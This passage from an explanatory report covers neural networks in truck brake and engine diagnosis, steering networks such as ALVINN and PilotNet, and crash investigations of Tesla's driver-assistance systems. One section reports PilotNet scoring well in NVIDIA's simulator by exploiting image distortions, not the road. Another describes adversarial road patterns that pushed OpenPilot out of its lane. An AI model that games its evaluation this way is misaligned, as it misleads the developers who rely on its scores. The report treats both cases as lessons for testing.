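| Temperature | 42 | 50 | 46% | 85% | 91% |
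| Static pressure | 144 | 131 | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Full apply | 338 | 25 | 93% | 90% | 88% |
| Full release | 293 | 91 | 76% | 82% | 89% |
| Snub pressure | 92 | 105 | 47% | 76% | 92% |

The networks clearly beat the rules of thumb on four of the tests. On the full-apply test, always answering "good" would have scored higher than the network, although it would have missed every bad graph. Smith's team duplicated the bad graphs during training until the network was about as accurate on them as on the good ones. If it was right on 88% of each, it would have caught 22 of the 25 bad graphs and wrongly flagged about 41 of the 338 good ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would have been false. The test set for this network probably contained only about 10 bad graphs, which is too few to measure reliably how often it misses them.

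A program with about 40 rules and a model of the truck made the final diagnosis by combining the networks' verdicts with measurements the technician had taken by hand. It then recommended a repair and tried to explain why. Smith reports that the program was always right when its inputs were correct, and that it could correct one wrong verdict out of the five by checking it against the others. Two or more verdicts would still be wrong on about 8% of trucks, given the accuracies in the table and assuming the networks' errors were independent. Smith considered occasional errors harmless because Eaton was advising on whole fleets, not individual trucks.

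Eaton delivered the system to its expert in February 1990 and tested it on two fleets. All 38 verdicts were correct. A network with 90% accuracy would have only about a 2% chance of getting all 38 right, and Smith wrote that the classifiers "shouldn't be doing this well". The expert suspected that newer trucks had better brakes and so produced easier graphs. Smith suggested that technicians might also have become better at running the tests. If few of the 38 graphs were bad, the field tests were a poor measure of how often the system misses bad ones. Even taken at face value, 38 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%.

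All these figures are Eaton's own claims, as is its estimate that the system would save $100,000 a year in the expert's travel expenses. Eaton had not yet equipped its other field stations, and only a third of them were using the test device. The system ran on computers in a workshop and was not connected to the brakes of a moving truck.

### Engine diagnosis at Ford

Ford was applying neural networks to engines at about the same time and had similar trouble finding reliable examples of faults. Ford's Kenneth Marko presented a test for newly built engines at a workshop on practical uses of neural networks, held by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in May 1994. *Neural Network Application to Comprehensive Engine Diagnostics* (Marko, 1994) describes how an electric motor turned the engine at about 150 revolutions per minute while sensors recorded the torque and four pressures. The measurement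 took less than a second.

Marko's group reassembled a single engine with deliberate faults. A network with 350 inputs distinguished among 28 faults and normal operation with over 98% accuracy. But the training and test data came from the same engine, and the group had to use artificial noise to imitate the differences between engines.

The group then obtained data from more than 1,000 pre-production engines, without a reliable record of which were faulty. The engineers labelled the clearest cases by eye and trained a network on data from 300 engines. They changed some of their labels after comparing them with the network's outputs, and repeated this until the two matched. On the remaining engines, the network's diagnoses matched an expert technician's in most cases, but nobody opened the engines to check whether the diagnoses were right.

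Changes in the factory, such as a different lubricating oil, could also shift the readings of healthy engines. Marko therefore proposed a simpler statistical test to accept or reject each engine, and used the network only to name the fault in a rejected one. A brake monitor could have the same problem if a fleet switched to a different make of lining.

Diagnosis is harder in a moving vehicle. In *Neural Network Application to Diagnostics and Control of Vehicle Control Systems*, an earlier test-track study, Marko reports that a network missed 4 of 154 misfires and raised 13 alarms on 7,432 samples labelled normal. Some of those 13 may have been real misfires that nobody had induced. However, he warns that these were the best results the data could give and that a practical system should not be expected to match them.

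Participants at the JPL workshop expected engine monitoring to become an important use of neural networks. But *A Decade of Neural Networks* (Kemeny and Thakoor, 1994) reports that neural networks had "not yet been accepted as routine procedures" in many such applications, even where their technical advantages were clear.

### Laboratory tests on air brakes

Raveendran and colleagues tried to diagnose a brake from wheel speeds alone. Trucks with anti-lock brakes already measure these, so the method needs no extra pressure sensors. They connected real air brake hardware to a simulation of a 16,200 kg truck braking in a straight line from 80 km/h, and reduced the torque of the front right brake by 10% or 20%. The classifier had to identify whether the brake was healthy, 10% weaker or 20% weaker.

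One study of truck brake diagnosis used 1,296 runs for training and 499 for testing. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right in 92% of cases. The study compared it with four other methods, and none of the five was a neural network.

Some of the test runs included conditions missing from the training data, such as a half-full truck, intermediate grip and random reductions in torque, which makes the result more convincing than one from near-copies of the training runs. But Raveendran and colleagues used the same simulated truck throughout, so the study does not show whether the classifier would work on a truck with different tyres, axles or brakes. They also imposed the loss of torque directly, whereas a worn or overheated brake may lose torque gradually during a stop.

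Related studies have also used random forests. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis of Air Brake System in Heavy Commercial Road Vehicles* (2020) applied decision trees and random forests to wheel speeds. *Unveiling brake faults in heavy vehicles with explainable AI* found that a random forest was about as accurate with only 20 selected features. These results support using machine learning for brake diagnosis, but they are not evidence about neural networks.

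Safe-D sponsored a different kind of test at Texas A&M University between 2019 and 2021. Researchers built a laboratory bench and used machine learning to estimate how fast air was leaking, based on pressure changes in the brake chamber. This estimate is more useful to a mechanic than a "good" or "bad" label because it could help predict how much the leak would lengthen the truck's stopping distance. Safe-D calls the method a "gradient descent model", but gradient descent can fit many kinds of model, including neural networks, so the name alone does not identify the type.

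### What Scania's data can and cannot show

In 2016 the truck maker Scania released data from trucks in everyday use for a contest at a data analysis conference. Researchers often use this data to study truck faults, but it does not measure how well a truck brakes. According to the *IDA 2016 Challenge* (2016), the air pressure system supplies air for both braking and gear changes. The positive examples are trucks on which a specific component of that system failed, and the negative examples are trucks with failures unrelated to the system. Scania removed the names of the measurements, so outsiders cannot tell which signals a model relies on.

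Fraunhofer IPT (2019), a German research institute, lists 60,000 training examples, of which 1,000 come from trucks with the fault. The contest set a cost of 10 for each needless check and 500 for each missed fault. Checking every truck in the training data would therefore cost 59,000 × 10 = 590,000, and checking none would cost 1,000 × 500 = 500,000.

A good model can do much better by checking only the trucks most likely to have the fault. If p is the probability of a fault, skipping the check has an expected cost of 500p, while doing it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The check is worthwhile if

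500p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10/510, which is about 2%.

A system that waited until it was more than 50% sure would skip far too many checks.

Scania (2016) names Camila Costa and Mario Nascimento as the winners. Their entry made 542 needless checks and missed 9 faults on a separate test set, so its score was

542 × 10 + 9 × 500 = 5,420 + 4,500 = 9,920.

They had compared several classification methods and ways of handling missing data. *Prediction of Failures in the Air Pressure System of Scania Trucks* (Gondek, Hafner and Sampson, 2016) describes the second-place entry, a random forest.

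Later researchers have tried neural networks on the same type of fault. For example, *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The paper introduces the task by warning of severe accidents caused by brake failure. That is a good reason to maintain the air system, but a prediction that one of its components will fail does not show whether the linings are worn or the pushrod strokes are long.

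Scania's newer data is even less relevant to brakes, because *SCANIA Component X Dataset* identifies "Component X" only as part of the engine. The dataset includes repair records and truck specifications, so it is useful for developing general methods of predicting failures, but a good result would still have to be repeated on brakes. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* lists the obstacles as the volume of data, the difficulty of detecting failures from sensors, and the search for a cost-effective compromise.

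### A neural network on data from working trucks

Ford Otosan, Ford's Turkish joint venture, funded a study of its F-Max trucks in Turkey and the rest of Europe. The study, *Prediction of Failures in Air Pressure System* by Farea, Mumcuoglu and colleagues, used 30 days of data from 77 healthy trucks and from 30 trucks that later needed a new air pressure unit. The signals included air pressures, brake pedal position, vehicle speed and whether the compressor was running.

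The researchers summarised the signals over 20-minute windows and trained a transformer to reconstruct data from healthy trucks. As with an autoencoder, a large reconstruction error suggests a fault. Data on speed and pedal use help the network distinguish heavy compressor use on a hilly delivery route from heavy use caused by a leak. Each truck's score was the median error over its data.

The system identified 25 of the 30 faulty trucks and raised false alarms on 11 of the 77 healthy ones. These figures are the manufacturer's own claim and are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result on these same 107 trucks and had already trained the system on 70% of the healthy data. The faulty trucks' data ran up to the failure, so the figures do not show how many days' warning a fleet would have received.

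Air system failures would be much rarer in an ordinary fleet than in this sample. If 10 trucks in a fleet of 1,000 were within a month of failing, the system would find about 8 of them at the reported rates. It would also raise about 141 false alarms, so only 1 alarm in 18 would be real.

The system could still be worth using. With the costs from Scania's contest, its false alarms and missed faults would add up to about 2,250, compared with 5,000 for checking no trucks and 9,900 for checking them all. But if each check cost 50 instead of 10, the total would be about 7,900, and it would be cheaper to ignore the system and wait for failures. Waiting might be acceptable if a failure would only leave a truck stranded at the roadside, but not if it could cause a crash.

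### Warnings and inspections

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 121 limits stopping distances for new vehicles with air brakes and requires a continuous warning to the driver if the reservoir pressure falls below 60 pounds per square inch. Separate federal rules limit pushrod stroke and require an inspection of commercial trucks at least once every 12 months.

UN Regulation No. 13, which applies in Europe and many other countries, also sets minimum braking performance. It requires a red warning signal for failures that prevent the vehicle from meeting that minimum and a yellow one for other defects that the vehicle's electronics detect.

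A pressure switch is enough to trigger a low-pressure warning, so a learned diagnosis would be more useful for faults that develop while the pressure still looks normal, such as a lengthening pushrod stroke. Inspectors currently find these faults by measuring the pushrod and examining hoses and couplings for leaks. Safe-D calls this work labour-intensive, subjective and inaccurate, and proposes a device that would make inspections easier and monitor the brakes on the road.

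Neither Smith nor Farea and colleagues claim that an authority accepted their system in place of an inspection. A manufacturer that wanted such approval could measure how often its system misses faults by having inspectors check the brakes on many trucks, including those the system classified as healthy.

### When a diagnosis changes the braking

Eaton's system only gave advice, but Raveendran and colleagues want theirs to act during the stop. When the classifier reports a fault, a controller would either change the braking force at individual wheels or adjust the steering to keep the truck straight.

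Researchers argue that a driver may react badly when a truck suddenly pulls to one side. In their simulation of a fully loaded truck, losing 20% of the torque on one front brake turned the truck by 2 degrees and lengthened the stop by 3.6 metres. A 30% loss turned it by 3 degrees, enough to take it out of its lane.

However, an accuracy of 92% looks much less impressive in this role, because the researchers plan a separate classifier for each of the four brakes. If each were right on 92% of stops and their errors were independent, all four would be right on only about 72% of stops. Some of these errors would matter little. A classifier that mistook a 20% loss for a 10% loss would still activate the controller, which corrects the truck's heading without needing to know the exact size of the fault.

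If the classifier missed a fault, the driver would have to cope without the controller's help. A false alarm might do no harm on a straight road, because there would be little to correct, but it could be dangerous if the controller tried to keep the truck straight while the driver was swerving around an obstacle. The straight-line stops used to test the classifier could not reveal this problem.

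## How does a neural network steer a car, and how does it fail in tests?

The truck controller that Raveendran and colleagues propose would correct the steering only after a brake fault. Other engineers have used neural networks to steer a car continuously. In the simplest design, the network turns a camera image into a steering command many times a second. Each command changes what the camera records next, and this closed loop makes the network much harder to test than one that only labels pictures.

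### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau built one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 came from a camera image of 30 × 32 points and 256 from a laser range finder. The last input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. All the inputs fed 29 hidden neurons, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle took the direction with the highest value. The network had about 37,000 weights.

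The correct steering direction for each training image was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. Pomerleau gave that direction a target value of 1 and gave directions progressively further from it 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10, so a small steering error counted less than a large one. He trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images because collecting enough real ones would have been difficult. On new generated images, the network chose a direction within two of the correct one about 90% of the time.

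ALVINN then drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing program had recently driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice that speed, though on a faster computer. The network's main advantage was that it took half an hour to train, while the conventional systems had taken many months to program and tune. The network performed poorly at forks, where its output could swing back and forth between the two roads.

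Later versions of ALVINN learned from a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that this training took less than five minutes. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* records that ALVINN drove on real highways in light traffic at 55 mph, but gives no failure rate.

### PilotNet

In 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA applied the same idea with far more data and computing power. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, DAVE-2, which NVIDIA later renamed PilotNet. It had nine layers and about 250,000 weights. The first layer standardised the image. The next five were convolutional, meaning they slid small filters across the image, so the same few weights could detect an edge anywhere in it. The last three combined the results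 into one number, 30 times a second.

That number was 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, the same bend to the left gives −0.02, and a straight road gives 0. Using r would not work, because it is infinite on a straight road.

Training minimised the average squared difference between the network's steering output and the human driver's steering. By March 2016 NVIDIA had collected about 72 hours of driving. Its engineers kept only the parts where the driver stayed in a lane, and included extra images of bends. The network's first layers came to respond to the outline of the road, even though nobody had marked lane lines or road edges in the images.

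On a typical drive near NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also covered 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without human intervention. The network controlled only the steering. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the car's adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

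### What a 98% score leaves out

Before each road test, NVIDIA ran the network in a simulator and calculated its "autonomy":

autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / length of test in seconds) × 100%.

The six seconds are an estimate of how long a person would need to take over, re-centre the car and switch the system back on. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 1 − 60/600, or 90%. Even a score of 98% means 72 seconds of human driving per hour, which is 12 interventions, or one every five minutes.

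The formula gives every intervention the same weight, whether the car was drifting onto an empty hard shoulder or towards a lorry. It doesn't account for speed or for the chance that nobody is ready to take over. The simulator counted an intervention only when the car was more than a metre from the centre of its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it would have crossed the line before an intervention was counted.

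NVIDIA later switched to a more informative measure, the average distance between failures. Early versions of PilotNet averaged about 10 km in the centre lane of the Garden State Parkway. If failures occur at random, a system with that average will complete a 10-mile (16 km) drive without a failure about one time in five, so the 2016 result was weak evidence of reliability.

By 2020 the system averaged about 500 km between takeovers on highways, using a single camera and no maps or radar. That figure excludes places where highways split or merge. It is a fifty-fold improvement, but at 100 km/h it still means a takeover about every five hours.

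### Why small errors grow

PilotNet uses imitation learning, in which a network learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate example, with the image as the input and the driver's steering as the correct answer.

The main weakness of training a neural network to steer from recordings of good drivers is that they stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images from anywhere else. A small steering error moves the car slightly off centre, where the next image is a little less like the training data, so the next error is likely to be larger. Eventually the car may reach a position that the training data did not cover at all.

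Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. If a network errs with probability ε per decision in the situations an expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes, on average, over T decisions.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. In one minute it makes 600 decisions, so it has about a 6% chance of making at least one mistake. If the car always recovers immediately, the expected number of mistakes is 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06. If instead the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too, the expected number is much higher. The first mistake comes halfway through the minute on average, leaving 300 decisions, so the expected number is about 0.06 × 300 = 18. The theoretical limit is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. Over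 two minutes, the expected number of mistakes doubles if the car can recover but roughly quadruples if it cannot.

Quadratic growth is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that behaviour cloning with a suitable training objective can limit the growth to a linear rate. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers' choices vary, and Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable with such experts.

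Steering angles are continuous, so a network will almost never match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting errors can grow exponentially, even if the machine itself is stable. For illustration, a 1-millimetre error that grew by 10% with each decision would reach 12 centimetres after 50 decisions and almost 14 metres after 100.

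Again, this can happen but does not always. When Foster and colleagues trained a network to control a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the network did not perform worse on longer tasks.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. Simchowitz and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that more complex networks may avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), however, cites their result as proof that changing the learning procedure is not enough. Both papers support collecting more varied data. Pomerleau had already reached a similar conclusion with ALVINN, writing that a network must also learn to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

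### Teaching a network to recover

NVIDIA's data-collection car had a camera on each side and one in the middle. An image from the left camera looks like the view from a car that has drifted left, so the engineers paired it with a command that would steer the car back within two seconds. They simulated views from other positions by distorting the images, assuming that everything below the horizon was flat ground.

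When NVIDIA first tried this on a small wheeled robot, the robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that it had learned to recover from being too far to one side, but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added training images shifted to imitate a change of direction, the robot stayed on the path.

A second remedy is to let the network drive and have an expert supply the correct action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) named this method DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and tested it on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. With ordinary behaviour cloning, extra laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls, because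 the laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

Ross and colleagues also explain when such corrections prevent quadratic growth. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a penalty of at most u, the total extra penalty is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the network itself gets into. This is a large improvement if u is small, as it would be for a slight drift in an empty lane, but it doesn't help if the first mistake causes a crash.

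On a real road, DAgger would require the network to drive the car while still making the mistakes it needs to learn from. A simulator avoids this danger but creates a new problem if it differs from the road.

### A network that exploited its simulator

NVIDIA's simulator replayed real video and distorted each frame to show what the camera would have recorded if the network had been steering. Until mid-2019, higher scores in this simulator went with better driving on the road, but after that the car became less stable even as the scores kept rising.

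The engineers found a clue when they accidentally included recordings of lane changes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly, following the human driver. The software treated the world as flat, so it bent objects such as lamp posts whenever it shifted the view. The networks were using this bending, which revealed how far the simulated car was from the human driver's path, and that path had been the correct answer during training. A network could therefore score well without using the road at all, but the distortions were absent on a real road.

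To measure the effect, NVIDIA recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver keeping to the left of the lane and once to the right. A network that steered by the road would stay in the centre in both simulations. If the driver was 1 metre off centre and the network followed by half a metre each time, it scored 50%. A score of 0% meant the driver's position had no influence. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. When NVIDIA trained them to follow lane centres marked by people, the score fell below 5%. Because drivers wander around the centre, the distortions no longer revealed the path the network was trained to follow.

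Bojarski and colleagues had in effect been tuning their networks to the simulator, and they discovered the mistake only through road tests. They deserve credit for publishing this, because it shows how developers can be misled by their own tests.

### One network or several

PilotNet began as an end-to-end system, in which a single network turned camera images into steering commands. The traditional alternative is a pipeline, in which perception finds the lanes and other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go, and planning chooses a path. A controller then turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Any of these parts may be a neural network.

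NVIDIA's engineers argue that passing results between modules loses information. A perception module might report a lane line and a parked car, but leave out the patched tarmac or the edge of the snow that a driver would use as a guide. Engineers also tune each module to its own target, such as accurate lane detection, and this may not produce the best driving. An end-to-end network can adjust all its parts at once.

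A pipeline is easier to check than an end-to-end network because engineers can test each module separately against labelled data. If a car swerves, they can look at whether perception missed a lane line or planning chose a bad path. Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could say where road recognition ended and steering began in the 2016 PilotNet. The 2020 review accepts that high performance means giving up detailed explanations.

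NVIDIA's PilotNet originally produced a steering angle, but by 2020 it produced a path of 100 points, one metre apart, which a separate controller followed. The same steering angle takes a car along different paths depending on the vehicle, the surface and the slope of the road, and a single angle does not show the system's planned path. The network also marked the lane boundaries and produced seven paths, including lane changes and exits, from which a navigation system chose. Other software could compare these paths with maps or the output of an obstacle detector. NVIDIA recommended using PilotNet as one component of a larger system with additional sensors.

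End-to-end designs have since gone on sale. In release notes from early 2024, Tesla said that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. The notes did not include the network's structure or failure rate.

### Changing the conditions

NVIDIA had an unplanned test of PilotNet on a moving car in the weeks before a trade show in Las Vegas in January 2017. The engineers had trained the network on a closed course during an unusually rainy spell. It drove less well when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course. The course had not moved, so the network had evidently come to depend on the scenery around it. Retraining on new recordings fixed both problems, and the car drove well throughout the show.

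In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) searched for such weaknesses systematically by altering recorded images until several networks trained for the same task disagreed. The driving networks were variants of the 2016 PilotNet, and the changes included different lighting and small black rectangles. In one case, slightly darkening an image changed a network's decision from a left turn to a right turn, towards a guard rail. These tests involved no moving car. The method misses any mistake that all the networks make together.

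In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) needed only one network at a time. They added effects such as rain, fog and blur to recorded images and counted an error if the steering angle changed by more than a set tolerance. They found thousands of errors in three networks that had done well in a public driving competition. A change in the weather should leave the correct steering much the same. But they also shifted images sideways, as NVIDIA did to imitate a car pointing in the wrong direction, and such a shift should change the steering. Some of the reported errors may therefore have been reasonable responses.

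Altered roads can also mislead lane-centring systems, which keep a car in the middle of its lane while a driver supervises. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed patterns that looked like dirt on the road and tested them against OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring system. They report that, in simulated scenarios built from recorded drives, the patterns made the car leave its lane more than 97% of the time, in under a second on average, which would leave a supervising driver very little time to react. The patterns were deliberate attacks, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary dirt or worn markings cause a failure.

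### Why recorded images are a poor test of driving

The easiest way to evaluate a steering network is to run it on recorded images and compare its output with what the human driver did. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well this comparison predicts actual driving. They trained 45 networks and let each one steer in CARLA, a driving simulator with traffic and pedestrians, while other software controlled the speed. They compared how often the car reached its destination with the network's error on recorded images, concentrating on the half of the results with the lowest error.

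For images from a single forward-facing camera, the correlation between low error and successful driving was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Differences in steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Three of their networks, tested in a town and weather that were missing from the training data, illustrate the problem:

| How the network was trained | Average squared steering error | Trips completed |
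| --- | --- | --- |
| One camera, no deliberate disturbances | 0.0066 | 4% |
| No extra weight on bends | 0.0065 | 36% |
| Extra weight on bends | 0.0066 | 56% |

Each percentage comes from 25 trips, so the gap between 36% and 56% could be chance. The gap between 4% and 56% is much too large to be chance, even though those two networks had the same steering error.

A network's average error doesn't show when its errors occur. Two networks could each drive for a minute at ten decisions a second and have the same average squared error of 1. The first is wrong by 1 degree every time, alternating between left and right, so the car wobbles slightly. The second is wrong by 10 degrees for six decisions in a row and perfect otherwise. At 35 km/h, those six decisions would turn a typical car about 22 degrees off course in 0.6 seconds. Codevilla and colleagues found a similar pattern in two networks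 with comparable errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

Recorded images also come mostly from places where a good driver has been, so they cannot show what the network will do after its first mistake. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side-facing cameras to the test, the correlation rose to 0.77. With the forward camera alone, measuring error by how often the network chose the wrong general direction (left, right or straight on) also raised the correlation, to 0.65. Adding up the errors over successive moments, which ought to reveal a steady drift, was no better than averaging their sizes.

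These results come from a simulator. Codevilla and colleagues expect the general conclusion to hold on real roads, but not necessarily the exact figures. A developer can still use recorded images to reject a bad network without a driving test, but has to test two good networks by having them drive to choose between them.

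## What has use on public roads shown?

Crash records from public roads can reveal failures that tests with simulators and recorded images miss. But the records describe whole vehicles, in which neural networks work alongside ordinary software, sensors and sometimes a supervising driver, so they rarely show what a network contributed to a crash.

### Supervised and driverless systems

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) are driver-assistance systems. They can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Both are Level 2 on SAE International's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5.

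A driverless system has nobody at the wheel to correct it. It usually works only within a limited operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions it is meant for, such as certain streets in certain cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Tesla now operates both driverless systems and systems with a driver at the wheel to correct them. In September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

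Crash figures for supervised and driverless systems are not directly comparable, because a supervising driver can prevent a crash by braking when the system makes a mistake, and can also cause one while the system is on. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found a driver in Texas had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. The car ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

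Drivers also choose where to use driver assistance. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and a system is as safe as they are on both. If people drive half their miles on motorways, they average 2.5 crashes per million miles. If 90% of the system's miles are on motorways, it averages 1.3 and looks almost twice as safe.

Companies also learn about crashes in different ways. A taxi operator can inspect its own cars, but Tesla relies largely on data that customers' cars send over a mobile connection. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US set off an airbag. If only airbag crashes were counted for one car and all police-reported crashes for another, equally safe car, the first would appear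 to have 82% fewer crashes.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes. By the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use:

| NHTSA's assessment | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
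| The driver unintentionally switched off the steering but not the cruise control | 111 | 0 |
| FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| The evidence was inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The total includes 377 crashes that NHTSA excluded as inconclusive, unrelated or another driver's fault, so it is not a count of crashes that Autopilot caused. NHTSA concentrated on the 211 frontal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of these, it could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 cases it was at least five seconds, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds. In 82% of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

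NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use it. When a driver steered by hand, Autopilot's steering switched off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other companies' systems paused and then resumed. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control. These findings concern the design of the whole system and do not show that its neural networks were inaccurate.

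On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, stating in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks, and could suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla recalled the vehicles voluntarily and did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

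A fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 was of the kind NHTSA wanted to prevent. A Tesla Model Y was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic when a tractor-trailer turned across its path, and the car hit the trailer's side. After inspecting the car and the scene, NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. This puts part of the fault on the driver, and NHTSA's wider finding puts part on Tesla's design for keeping drivers attentive. But NHTSA did not publish whether a camera failed to capture the trailer, a network failed to recognise it, or other software did not command braking, so the public record does not show whether a learned component was at fault.

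NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a query into the recall the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and preliminary tests of updated cars. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The 20 crashes justified a closer look, but without the number of miles driven before and after the update, they cannot show whether crashes became less frequent.

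### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and at red lights

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras could not see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether this run-time monitor works.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This suggests a fault in perception, which neural networks commonly handle, but NHTSA has not identified the faulty component.

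Tesla began updating the monitor in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The investigation was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

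A separate investigation concerns traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports involved cars driving through red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Many of the reports were owner complaints, which NHTSA had not yet verified.

By December 2025 NHTSA had received 62 complaints. Several cars ran a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. A neural network with fixed weights could repeat a mistake like this, but so could a wrong map or a fault in conventional software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla what the system perceived before each crash and whether that conflicted with its map. The answers could help distinguish these explanations.

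The four investigations compare as follows:

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles covered | Crashes counted | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot and driver attention | August 2021 | 2,031,220 in the recall | 956 reviewed | Closed in April 2024 |
| Whether the recall worked | April 2024 | 2,031,220 | 20 | Apparently open |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3,203,754 | 9 | Open in July, with no reported outcome since |
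| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 14 | Apparently open |

"Apparently open" means Digital Trends listed no outcome in its October 2026 timeline. The vehicle numbers count cars with the system, not cars that crashed. They overlap, so adding them would count some vehicles more than once.

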